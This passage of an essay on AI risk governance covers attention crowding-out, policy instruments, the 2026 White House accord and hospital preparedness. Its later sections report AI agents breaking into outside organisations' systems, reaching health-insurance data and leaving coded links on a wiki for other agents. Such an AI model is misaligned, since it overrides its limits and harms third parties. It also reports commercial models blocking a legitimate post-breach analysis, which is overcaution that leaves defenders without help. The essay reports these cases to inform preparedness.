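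In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes concludes only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones. This seems right about what people say they care about, but it is weaker evidence about institutions. A participant could raise their ratings of every risk at once, but boards and legislatures have limited time to discuss them.

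### Money, research and laws

Arvind Narayanan, who had once made the distraction argument, wrote in response to the paper that he had been wrong and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He distinguished distraction in individual opinion, which the experiments test, from distraction among the coalitions that influence policy, and thought neither had happened. He gave the example of President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which he thought had benefited both the people worried about safety and the people worried about ethics, even though the two groups were generally unwilling to work together.

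Swoboda and colleagues also cite the order, which dealt with bias, fraud, disinformation and job losses just after a summer of headlines about extinction. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models, partly because, he said, it overlooked smaller, specialised models. Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit did concentrate on existential risk. Swoboda and colleagues consider this natural for an international meeting, just as a climate summit discusses global warming and leaves air pollution to others.

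People who doubt that distant risks take attention from present ones draw much of their evidence from a 2023 analysis by Grunewald, which looked for displacement in policies, search data and funding. Searches for AI ethics and related harms had held steady or grown, except perhaps for copyright, where interest seemed to fall slightly when interest in existential risk rose. Grants had also continued. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, months after warnings about extinction reached the front pages, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, about four times as much per year.

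These data make the most extreme version of the charge implausible, but they can't show what would have happened without the warnings. ChatGPT increased interest in nearly everything to do with AI, and work on present harms might have grown even faster if it hadn't had to compete with the warnings for attention. Foundations also take months to decide on grants, so any change in their priorities might not yet have affected payments by late 2023.

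The two sides can also disagree about whether the same budget shows crowding out. Suppose donors spend $100 million a year on AI problems, all of it on present harms. Warnings of catastrophe then bring in new donors, and the total rises to $150 million, of which $40 million goes to catastrophic risks. Present harms now get $110 million, so they have been crowded out only if the measure is their share of the total, which has dropped from 100 to 73 percent. A parliamentary committee with a fixed 20 hearing days a year can't expand in this way, so crowding out is more likely in legislative calendars than in philanthropy.

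How researchers divide their effort is harder to establish, and counts of papers are at best a rough guide to how staff spend their time. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) counted 1,178 papers on AI safety and reliability published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five leading AI companies and six American universities. The companies concentrated increasingly on work done before a model's release, such as testing and alignment (training a model to behave as intended). Only academics still paid attention to ethics and bias. Just 4 percent of the company papers and 6 percent of the academic ones dealt with high-stakes issues that arise once models are in use, such as persuasion, misinformation, and medical or financial applications.

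That last figure matters to a hospital that uses AI. Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives for it, even though it looks like crowding out, because a company has little to gain by publishing research on the harms of products it is selling. Their definition of alignment research includes much of the ordinary training that turns a raw language model into a usable chatbot, so the counts can't be used to compare how many people study extinction and how many study bias. The counts are also estimates by a group with a cause, the AI Disclosures Project, which wants outside researchers to have access to data on AI in use. An OpenAI model helped to sort the papers.

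Attention to distant risks may therefore still displace attention to present ones at this level. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the wider literature, cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues for the view that influential governance agendas make documented harms less visible, and concludes that the Zurich experiments do not settle questions about funding, expertise and regulatory attention. All the data also predate the summer of 2026, when AI agents broke into outside organisations and warnings about loss of control became far more common. Displacement might therefore be occurring now even if it was not in 2023.

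### Inside an organisation

The theory of attention in organisations gives some idea of what to expect on a hospital board. Ocasio (1997), in *Towards an Attention-Based View of the Firm*, argued that what a firm does depends on where its decision-makers direct their time and effort. They attend to *issues* (problems, opportunities and threats) and *answers* (the actions available to them). They can handle only a few of either at once, and their situation influences which ones they handle more than their personalities do. The firm creates much of that situation through its rules, meetings and reporting lines.

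Ocasio cited field experiments on littering to show how much situations matter. People littered less in a clean place than in a dirty one. In the clean place, they littered even less after watching somebody else litter, apparently because the sight reminded them that they shouldn't.

If Ocasio is right, trustees' private worries are a poor guide to how their board spends its time. A trustee who lies awake over *AI 2027* will still spend the meeting on the budget if the budget is on the agenda and the scenario isn't. The software contract has the further advantage that the board can settle it by signing or refusing. The two pages offer no such choice, so the board may well discuss them for 15 minutes and move on, or never reach them. The danger of crowding out seems greater once somebody makes the scenario a standing item, with a quarterly report and a member of staff to write it.

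A board can take up a new subject without necessarily neglecting others. *Research frontiers on the attention-based view of the firm* (Joseph, Laureiro-Martinez and colleagues, 2024), which Ocasio co-wrote, reviews work on the theory and rejects the reading that attention is a fixed stock. It puts more weight on the quality of attention, including whether it is focused and whether it lasts. The review describes a study by Mack and colleagues of American banks between 2002 and 2010. Banks whose top managers gave focused and consistent attention were more likely to respond to the mortgage crisis by cutting their exposure to property loans. Boynton studied transcripts of companies' calls with investors from 2003 to 2017 and found that, in firms with broad technical knowledge, managers who looked further ahead were better at turning that knowledge into growth.

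Looking ahead can evidently help, but neither result is about AI, and neither shows whether a distant risk pushed a present one off the agenda. To test that, researchers could send a briefing on AI scenarios to the boards of 50 hospitals, send nothing to 50 others, and compare the minutes of their meetings a year later. Suppose the boards without the briefing spent an average of 20 minutes per meeting on the AI their hospitals already used. If the briefed boards spent ten, the scenarios would have taken attention from present concerns. If they spent 25, the scenarios would have drawn attention to those concerns, perhaps because trustees who had read about Agent-2 started asking which systems the discharge software could reach.

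The hospital's chair can try a cruder version by reading the past year's minutes. If they record no review of the AI that the wards already use, *AI 2027* can't be the reason, because the board hasn't discussed it yet.

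## Whether policymakers can carry the task

If a board's minutes contain no discussion of AI, the chair can still say that governments are dealing with the larger dangers. That answer holds only if governments have the means to change the outcome and their conclusions reach everyone else, which are both premises of the argument for specialisation.

### The instruments

A government can require a licence before anyone trains or distributes a powerful model. It can order audits, in which outsiders check whether a developer's controls work. It can use export controls to keep advanced chips and software from particular countries. It can also fund research into risks and defences, and sign treaties that commit rival states to the same limits. A hospital can do none of these things, so the premise is right about who holds the instruments, but it is harder to say how well they work.

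In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that licences and export controls can keep powerful AI in a few hands. Many organisations publish their code, data and training methods, and a state or a rich company can afford to train a leading model. Training gets cheaper as hardware and algorithms improve, so inspectors would have to watch more and more data centres, and criminals can ignore licensing rules.

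On 16 November 2026 the American Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese entities can rent computing power. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China was ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced it could buy under licence, while it tried to build its own supply. He thought China was probably many years behind. Bessent was defending his own government's policy, but if he is right, the controls have delayed China, which is using the delay to reduce its dependence on American chips.

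### Nonproliferation and resilience

*Nonproliferation* policies limit how many actors can obtain powerful AI. They include export controls, licences for powerful models and bans on *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run. Nonproliferation appeals most to people who expect superintelligence, because a government could watch five developers much more easily than 5,000. *Resilience* is the capacity of a society or organisation to withstand harm and recover from it, whatever its source. Policymakers who pursue resilience assume that some dangerous AI will get out and try to limit the damage, for example by encouraging software developers to defend their products with AI.

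Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience over nonproliferation, which they argue concentrates the market in a few companies and makes everyone else depend on them. When many products run on one model, a flaw in that model exposes all of them, much as computer worms in the 2000s exploited the widespread use of Microsoft Windows. A single leak can defeat a policy that relies on keeping the model secret. Safety research also suffers because only the developers' own staff have deep access to the models.

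Most of the resilience policies that "AI as Normal Technology" proposes, such as protecting a free press, hiring technical experts into government and requiring reports of accidents, would help however AI develops. But the paper acknowledges that a few would help only if AI is a normal technology, and might make a superintelligence harder to control. These include promoting competition through open models, making AI widely available for defence, and having several competing regulators instead of one.

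A government has to decide on these policies before it knows which kind of AI it will face. Suppose, with invented figures, that releasing a powerful open model would bring a benefit of 10 if AI is a normal technology, and a loss of 100 if the release made a superintelligence harder to control. If p is the probability of the bad case, release is worthwhile when

10(1 − p) > 100p,

which means when p is below 1 in 11, or about 9 percent. The sceptical and concerned forecasters who put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.12 and 20 percent would probably choose opposite policies, even if they agreed on every other figure.

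Narayanan and Kapoor advise policymakers to pursue the riskier measures cautiously for now and to be more prepared to change course. This is good advice for reversible policies. A government could merge two regulators within a year or so, but it can't recall an open model that thousands of people have downloaded. Restrictions are easier to lift, at least in principle, although the companies that profit from them would lobby to keep them. Open release of the most capable models therefore seems to call for more caution than the other measures.

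They also argue that nonproliferation can help create the danger it is meant to prevent. A developer that doesn't trust users may leave safety decisions to the model, and then give it more autonomy and more private data, such as a user's search history, so that it can decide well. This is a fair warning about product design, but it has little force against chip controls, which don't require anyone to give a model more power.

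### Evidence that experts can't collect alone

Narayanan and Kapoor want policymakers to take an active part in reducing uncertainty about AI, because experts can't do it alone. Researchers can study accidents that companies disclose, but companies may not disclose them unless a law requires it. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, draws on news reports, so it includes only incidents that journalists heard about and chose to cover.

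Officials can also tell researchers what evidence they could act on. Several policymakers and advisory bodies have said they find it useful to know the *marginal risk* of open models, meaning how much danger these add compared with closed ones. Researchers can answer that question more easily than whether open models are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to consider what evidence a policy would produce when weighing its advantages and disadvantages. For instance, open models help outsiders study risks, while closed models make it easier to monitor how people use AI.

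If they are right, a government can't just wait for specialists' conclusions. It has to know enough to ask for the right evidence, and its members have to be willing to listen to the answer.

### What gets a legislator's attention

In *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) tested what makes American state legislators pay attention to AI. Working with an AI think tank, they emailed more than 7,300 legislative offices in late 2021 and randomly assigned each office one of six messages. Some messages told a story, some gave expert information with a fact sheet, and the control messages only described the think tank. Each type came in two versions, one about economic and technological competition and one about ethics. The stories included the growing rivalry between the United States and China and the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition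 error.

The researchers recorded whether anyone clicked on the links, registered for a webinar on AI policy, or attended it. Expert information raised engagement by 28 percent over the control and stories raised it by 34 percent, and the researchers concluded that the two were equally effective. Offices responded equally to the economic and ethical versions.

The percentages are relative, so the effects may be smaller than they sound. If 5 percent of the control offices had responded, expert information would have raised the figure to 6.4 percent and stories to 6.7 percent. If a third of the offices received each kind of message, about seven more offices would have responded to stories than to expert information.

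The experiment doesn't establish whether legislators can tell a good argument from a good story, because clicking on a link takes a moment and expresses no opinion, and a member of staff may have done it. The stories were also about real events and an existing rivalry, so the experiment doesn't show how legislators would respond to an invented future such as *AI 2027*. It does suggest that a vivid account could reach them as easily as a careful one.

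Attention doesn't always bring support, either. In *When “Tried and True” Advocacy Strategies Backfire*, Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021) found that stories can undermine state legislators' support for childcare policies. Theories of lobbying assume that information changes which bills legislators support, but Zelizer (2018) pointed out in *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* that there was little direct evidence for this. In an interview for the Niskanen Center, an American think tank, he describes an experiment in which he briefed about 75 legislators in a southern state on real bills, with random assignment, to see whether their positions changed. The Center calls his account of lawmakers optimistic and says they take cues from their best-informed colleagues and follow when those colleagues change their minds. If so, a legislature may need only a few members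 who understand AI well.

Policymakers' willingness to listen may not last. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) combines a survey of 129 state legislators with case studies of AI laws passed between 2019 and 2022. In those years the parties often cooperated, partly because legislators deferred to nonpartisan experts, especially academics. Advocates could also present a bill as a matter of, say, insurance or policing, whichever would meet less resistance. Cooperation became harder as lobbyists coordinated better and legislators moved from soft measures to stricter rules. The survey's response rate was only about 2 percent, so the case studies are probably the better evidence.

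### Technical staff in Congress

The demands on legislators have grown. State legislatures introduced nearly 150 AI bills between 2019 and 2022. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* reports that they had introduced 1,346 in 2026. In Congress, two representatives released an almost 270-page draft framework for frontier models. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that trains congressional staff, says staff come to him because their boss "wants to do something on AI" and has given them no other direction.

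In 1972 Congress created its own expert body, the Office of Technology Assessment, to advise committees on complex technologies. A board with equal weight for both parties approved its reports. The office produced about 750 of them before Congress abolished it in the 1990s as part of a push for smaller government. A team at the Government Accountability Office has done similar work since 2019 and now has more than 100 staff. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute calls it "better than nothing", but not a full replacement.

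The old office cost $45 million a year in today's money when it closed. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google together spent $48.5 million on lobbying last year, though much of the Meta and Google money went on subjects other than AI. Congress could evidently afford to spend about as much on advice as the companies spend to influence it, but Kosar thinks it lacks the will because voters already believe it has too many staff.

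Fellowships fill part of the gap. *What I Learned Serving as an AI Fellow in the U.S. Congress* (Wagstaff, 2026) is by a machine-learning researcher who worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory for 19 years before advising Senator Mark Kelly on AI in 2023 and 2024. If legislators do follow their best-informed colleagues, one such adviser can influence more than one office. But fellows leave after a year or two, and critics say too many fellowships have links to the technology industry.

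Other countries have kept more expertise in public institutions. Germany never closed its equivalent of the American office, and its parliament had a study of generative AI within six months of ChatGPT's launch. Britain exempts its AI Security Institute from the usual limits on civil service pay so that it can compete for technical staff. The American weakness is therefore a political choice. Transformer warns that while it persists, briefings sponsored by AI companies fill the gap.

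### Who gains from a focus on AGI

Some critics think AI companies want politicians to worry about AGI. *AGI Hype*, an essay on an online forum, argues that if AGI arrives, the consequences for the industry are unclear whatever the rules are. If it doesn't, rules for present AI would restrain the companies, while rules for AGI would leave them free to profit from ordinary products. A company that cared only about its profits should therefore prefer politicians to write rules for AGI. The essay acknowledges that incentives can't show what executives intend.

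The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, adds that promises of AGI attract investment and give governments an excuse not to act on the AI people already use. It also objects that such talk presents technologists as authorities on fields they know little about, while nurses, for example, have had to fight for a say in how hospitals use AI. It cites a survey published in March 2025, in which 76 percent of nearly 500 AI researchers thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

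That survey is weaker evidence than it looks, because the question was about a method, not a date. A researcher could answer "unlikely" and still expect AGI soon from a new technique. Xavier (2026) notes in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* that many recent gains came from changes to how developers refine models after initial training, and from letting models do more computing when they answer a question.

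One problem with the table of incentives is that it assumes rules for AGI would not burden companies today. This was largely true of the White House commitments of 2023 on future models, but it became less true once existing models started breaking into other organisations' servers, because rules against that restrict products companies already have. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has nearly the opposite suspicion. According to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), he warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for new regulations that would form a "moat" against competitors. A large developer might well welcome expensive licences and oppose rules on copyright, so critics need to say which rules they think it wants.

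The usual reply is that independent researchers share the concern. Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known people to voice it, is a university professor. Company marketing can't easily explain the high estimates of extinction risk that many researchers gave in the AI Impacts survey, which probably underrepresented the companies' staff. But other respondents thought the risk was very small, and Field and colleagues found that university researchers were the more sceptical group about explosive growth.

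The companies can exploit the concern even though they did not invent it. As one commenter on *AGI Hype* observed, dishonest people may have reasons to predict AGI even if it is about to arrive. Legislators would do better to ask what a bill would require of a company next year than to guess at the company's motives. The commenter also thought that policies for current harms might be among the best protections against AGI, since harms from AGI would arise in similar ways. If that is right, politicians have less need to choose between addressing current harms and preparing for AGI than the essay suggests.

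### What governments did in 2026

On 29 September 2026, executives of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general.) Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a one-page document with four layers of control. Companies are to monitor their models during training and use, partly to stop them from hacking other systems. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, an external auditor checks it again, and an independent committee of the company's board reviews the results.

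The accord has no enforcement mechanism, and Baker Botts notes that it doesn't appear to apply to the rest of the industry. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. However, Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering giving the agreement legal force.

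After a meeting on 3 December, Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported that the companies had agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. The companies could therefore hire auditors a month before they have the standards for the auditors to check. They will also "aim" to have the board committees meet by the end of January.

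Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the accord and asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI assessments, so she would gain from stricter requirements. The question is still a good one, because each company will hire the auditor who judges it.

The European Union has more formal power. Since August 2026, its AI Act has allowed the European Commission to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test their models, order models withdrawn, and fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Illinois requires audits by law instead of relying on companies to keep voluntary promises. Officials need the skill and will to use such powers, but the White House has given up even the option of imposing fines for breaking the accord.

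American companies are still subject to existing law. The FTC is investigating several of them for possible unfair or deceptive practices, and a company that publicly promised controls it didn't have might face a similar inquiry. A federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, is considering whether existing liability laws can hold AI companies responsible for harm.

In September the United States and China also agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The aims listed in Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* include sharing good practice for testing advanced models and setting up a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents. Bessent said that when Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that no major military operation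 should begin without human involvement.

The US-China agreement on human control of military AI falls short of a treaty. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included it. The Chinese account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), says more generally that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Leaving scenarios of military AI errors to governments assumes that governments have written them, but Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that there are still too few concrete scenarios of how such errors could start or prolong a war.

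### Whether the conclusions arrive

A hospital can benefit from government action without hearing about it. If the accord's controls stop a model from breaking out of a test, the hospital's computers are safer. This is the best argument for leaving the matter to others, but it applies only to dangers that developers can stop at the source, and the accord contains no instructions for hospitals if the controls fail.

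Such instructions may still come. Crowell & Moring report that the Super Intelligence Force will coordinate with critical infrastructure providers, among others, and produce a report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, which would be about 1 February 2027 if counted from its announcement on 4 October. Somebody would then have to turn that national report into a page that a hospital could use.

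Xavier proposes rules for public bodies that would remain usable whether AI progress slows, continues or speeds up. An institution would decide in advance which capabilities or patterns of incidents trigger stricter access controls or a suspension, and would review the arrangement every three or six months. The hospital board's rule for putting *AI 2027* back on the agenda works similarly. Xavier hasn't tested the framework, and he stresses that AI serves public bodies well only if they change their routines, train their staff and decide who is responsible. A ministry can require a hospital to make these changes, but the hospital has to make them itself.

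Policymakers also need information from the organisations that use AI. The American software company Epic developed a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, which seemed highly accurate in internal tests. In hospitals, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, the tool missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. It had learned to rely partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which treat sepsis, so in the tests it could recognise patients whom doctors had already identified. A regulator with only the company's results would have had little reason to object. Staff on the wards were the ones who could see that the tool was failing, and a policy of resilience relies on organisations like theirs to notice such failures and respond.

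## What ordinary organisations need to know and prepare for

Before switching on Epic's sepsis tool, a hospital could have asked a doctor to compare its alerts with the patients who developed sepsis, and given someone the authority to turn it off. An ITWeb column recommends that organisations start with ordinary matters like these, such as who approves an AI system, who checks its outputs and who is accountable when it fails. Boards should also establish who can halt a launch and whether staff can challenge a decision they consider unsafe.

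A hospital board can answer these questions, unlike most questions about superintelligence. Suppose the discharge software leaves a blood thinner off a patient's list of medicines. A doctor who reads every discharge letter may catch the mistake. But if the doctors have stopped reading closely because the letters are usually right, the patient may have a stroke. This could happen with today's AI. As the columnist points out, an unreliable system can do major harm if people give it access and authority and don't supervise it.

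The columnist also recalls the Y2K scare, when people feared that computers would fail in January 2000 because many of them stored years as two digits. The columnist argues that talk of an apocalypse made a repairable engineering problem seem beyond human control. The comparison is a good one, but it also supports the case for heeding early warnings, because organisations repaired their systems after somebody had warned them about a failure that hadn't happened yet. A hospital that fixed only the date faults it could already see in 1998 would have missed most of them.

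### The case for looking further

Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, writes on his blog One Useful Thing that many organisations plan a decade ahead and allow for recessions, elections and natural disasters, but that he found very few that allowed for better AI. He partly blames how people discuss the subject, because managers will not plan at all if they think superintelligence is the only future to plan for. He describes four futures, in which AI stops improving, improves steadily, improves exponentially or reaches AGI, and recommends planning for all of them. Even if AI stops improving, he expects years of disruption, because organisations have barely begun to build existing AI into their work and criminals can already use it for phishing.

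Mollick wrote this in 2024, when GPT-4o was a leading model. AI has since improved a great deal, so an organisation that had planned only for a plateau would have been wrong within two years.

Dardaman and Gupta (2023), in *Asking Better Questions*, complain that educators, public servants and business leaders keep having to write AI policies after each surprise. They recommend forecasting, and describe an internal market at Google in which more than 10,000 employees made over 175,000 predictions. A hospital can't copy that, and even good forecasters have often misjudged AI, but it can take the method's first step, which is to write a question so precisely that everyone will later agree on the answer. "Will AI become dangerous to hospitals?" is too vague. A board could instead ask, "Will the national cybersecurity agency report before 2028 that an AI agent entered a hospital's systems?" and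 watch for the answer without assigning a probability.

Consultancies give managers other advice. BCG, which funded Dardaman and Gupta's work, tells chief executives to prepare for "jagged" AI by investing in skills, incentives and culture. Gartner's *5 Ways AGI Could Unfold* describes five views of AGI: that it is imminent, impossible, unpredictable, irrelevant or best understood as a guiding vision. It pairs most of them with signs to look for. For example, someone who thinks AGI is impossible should expect advances to slow and hype to fade, and should reconsider that view from time to time.

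Both firms sell advice, and Gartner's page invites readers to get in touch and buy some, so these texts are better evidence of what managers are told than of what they should do. Gartner's habit of asking what would count against a belief is sound, but a board can't use "hype fades" as a trigger because nobody could say on which day it happened. Neither firm offers much advice here for an organisation whose main worry is that its computers might stop working.

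### Why a sceptic might want hospitals to prepare

In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that hospitals should not be complacent about AI, even though they expect it to change the economy slowly and regard catastrophic misalignment as speculative. They were replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepted their view of the labour market but thought AI dangerous enough to justify extraordinary government restrictions on what companies may release.

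Ordinary organisations may face AI-enabled attacks before AI changes how they work. AI changes employment only as fast as companies build products, reorganise work and satisfy regulators, which takes years, but attackers can use a new capability without doing any of this. How much damage they do depends on whether the capability helps them more than it helps defenders, and on how well defenders have prepared. A hospital with weak defences could therefore be in danger this year even if AI takes decades to transform office work.

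Kapoor and Narayanan favour defence through resilience, which needs action by a "much wider set of actors" than nonproliferation does. The organisations they name include schools, hospitals, power grids, small businesses and government systems that currently can't defend themselves well. For these they recommend AI-assisted *red-teaming*, in which testers use AI to look for weaknesses before attackers do, and *bug bounties*, which pay outside experts for reporting flaws. They estimate that openly available models are only months behind the best closed ones, so restricting the closed ones would delay attackers only briefly.

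The early internet is a precedent. Worms spread across networks, and 15-year-olds brought down leading shopping sites. Better browsers, automated testing and faster repairs eventually improved the defences, without limits on who could own a computer. Programs that search for software flaws far faster than any person have been freely available for years, and defenders benefited because they had deeper access to their own systems than attackers did.

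The precedent is less reassuring for a hospital than for a software company. Those tools helped defenders who had staff to run them and fix the problems they found, and a small hospital may have only one IT manager, who also has other duties. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that attackers had the advantage for a time and that the transition to AI won't be smooth by default. They want government to pay for defences, run early-warning systems and share information quickly, but they doubt that the American federal government is good at any of this.

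Resilience also raises a question of fairness. Kapoor and Narayanan count it as an advantage that resilience imposes no costs on AI companies, but this means somebody else has to pay. A hospital chair might reasonably ask why money for nurses should be spent on protection against other people's products. That is a good argument for public funding or for making developers contribute, but it doesn't justify leaving backups unprotected until the funding is settled.

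So a sceptic about superintelligence can favour wide preparation. The preparation needed is more limited than some advocates of awareness would like. A hospital doesn't need to have a view on AGI or read *AI 2027*, but someone there needs to know that AI-run intrusions happen and roughly what they look like to the organisation under attack.

### How AI reached outsiders in 2026

In July 2026 the start-up Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for others to use, found an intruder in part of its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the whole operation to an autonomous system of AI agents, which had reached a limited set of internal datasets and some of the company's credentials. The company found no sign that anyone had tampered with the public models. It didn't know at first that the agents were OpenAI's.

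OpenAI then searched its records for other cases. *OpenAI alerts more than 100 organisations over rogue AI agent activity* (Reuters, 2026) reports that by October the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, though none of the cases was as serious as the Hugging Face breach. The agents also used small sites. Fortune (2026) reports that between May and July they made close to 30 edits to a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher, leaving links to help one another with their tasks.

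About a hundred organisations is a tiny fraction of those with computers online, so any particular hospital was very unlikely to be among them. But the number covers only what one developer had found out about its own agents, and leaves out anything done by other developers' agents or by criminals.

The case closest to the hospital's concerns happened in Australia. On 19 June, local time, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending tried and failed to get unpublished data from a national health institute. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports OpenAI's assurance that the agent saw no personal health records.

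Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. At 2.42 am on 10 September, it emailed the Medicare agency's address for public tip-offs. Agency staff found the message during a daily inbox check at 2.12 pm on 11 September, almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September, and the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator heard about it nine days after the email.

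Somebody at the agency read about the break-in 84 days after it happened, but OpenAI had taken nearly 83 of those days to write. The agency's slow inbox therefore made little difference this time, but it could matter much more next time because developers have become quicker to send warnings. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that the company alerted New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours. If a warning takes two days to arrive and then sits unread for a day and a half, the recipient has made the delay 75% longer.

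The agency had apparently not detected the intrusion itself. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that it might never have come to light without the email. He also suggested that Australian organisations spend more on protecting their websites, and rightly added that other people could do deliberately what his company's agents had done by accident. OpenAI was by then spending over $500,000 a day searching for further incidents. If a developer needs that much effort to find out which systems its own agents have entered, organisations such as hospitals can't count on a prompt warning.

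Other companies' models also escaped during tests. Anthropic's models entered three organisations' systems. Nairametrics' *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations after rogue AI agent incidents* (2026) reports that Meta disclosed a similar case in August, in which a configuration error gave a model internet access it wasn't supposed to have.

ITWeb's columnist attributes such incidents to failures of permissions and supervision, and objects to saying that a system has "gone rogue" because the phrase obscures the role of the people who set it up. That explanation fits Meta's account of its own incident better than OpenAI's, since CyberScoop reports that OpenAI concluded the Hugging Face breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security. The distinction matters for predicting how often such incidents will recur, because a company can correct a wrong setting in an afternoon, but nobody yet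 knows how to guarantee that an agent will stay within its instructions. It matters less to the owner of an affected server, such as the Australian agency, which had bought nothing from OpenAI and had no influence over how OpenAI supervised its agents.

### Losing a model

An organisation that buys AI runs the risk that the product will stop working. For example, the American order of June 2026 against two of Anthropic's models could have left a hospital in Manchester without its letter-writing software overnight, if the software ran on one of them. The European Commission can also order models withdrawn, which could have the same effect.

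Not all orders and pauses have this effect. If a developer delays a new model, customers keep the old one. They did when the White House asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6, and they mostly would under two proposals that BCG describes. In July Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind suggested an American standards body with the power to approve new models before release, and more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the government to help build tools for slowing frontier AI. A hospital should worry about a delayed release only if it has signed a contract for features that don't exist yet.

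Hugging Face faced a third kind of shortage during its emergency. It wanted to use AI to work out what the intruder had done, but the first commercial models it tried had safety restrictions that blocked the work, presumably because the records of an attack look a lot like instructions for one. Security Affairs' *AI Agents Turned Into Attackers* reports that Hugging Face switched to an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, running on its own machines. Hugging Face advises other defenders to have such a model tested and ready in advance. Most hospitals would struggle to do this themselves, but they could ask whether the security firm they would ring in an emergency has done so.

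### How scenario planning works

Scenario planning is a way to prepare for several futures without deciding which is likeliest. Practitioners differ on details, but the usual steps are these:

1. Choose a decision and a period, such as a three-year software contract.
2. List what could change the outcome, and separate what is already under way from what could still go either way.
3. Take the two or three uncertainties that matter most and write a short, consistent account of how each could turn out.
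4. Put the current plan into each account and note where it breaks.
5. Look for measures that help in several accounts, and mark those that help in only one.
6. Try the cheap measures on a small scale, and choose signs that would show which account is coming true.

Rohrbeck and Kum (2018), in *Corporate foresight and its impact on firm performance*, divide foresight work into *perceiving*, *prospecting* and *probing*. Perceiving means noticing what is changing, and prospecting means working out what it implies and what to do. Probing means testing the answer with a prototype, trial or small project. They score a firm's overall practice by its weakest part. On their four-level scale, a hospital board that reads widely and holds excellent discussions but never tests anything would score 4, 4 and 1, so its overall level would be 1.

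Mollick warns that the method takes a while to learn and longer to carry out, and he suggests using a language model for much of the work. A board could try this in an afternoon, though it would be unwise to give an outside service a list of the hospital's weak points.

Neighbouring organisations can also plan together. World Economic Forum (2023) describes research on organisations that did so amid the uncertainty of Brexit. They noticed factors each would have missed alone, and came to think they could jointly influence some things that each had considered beyond its control.

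Many plans probably fail when someone has to act on them. World Economic Forum (2025) reports a survey of 400 senior executives at very large companies, in which 81 percent used foresight for operational purposes such as setting goals, but many struggled to make it part of their strategy.

### Whether foresight pays

Few researchers have checked whether organisations that study the future do better afterwards, because the benefits can take years to appear and much else happens in the meantime. Rohrbeck and Kum questioned managers at large European companies in autumn 2008, kept usable answers from 83 of them, and looked up in 2015 how the companies had done.

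They scored how much foresight each firm needed, based on the complexity and volatility of its surroundings, and compared that with how much it practised. They called a firm "vigilant" if the two matched, "vulnerable" if it did too little, "in danger" if it did far too little, and "neurotic" if it did more than it needed. Just over a third of the firms were vigilant, nearly half did too little and 16 percent did too much.

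Seven years later, vigilant firms made up 63 percent of the most profitable fifth in their industries and 24 percent of the least profitable fifth. Their average profitability was 16 percent, compared with 12 percent for the whole sample, and the stock market value of the listed ones had grown by 75 percent, compared with 25 percent for the sample. Neurotic firms were more than a third less profitable than vigilant firms, and their market value had fallen by 6 percent.

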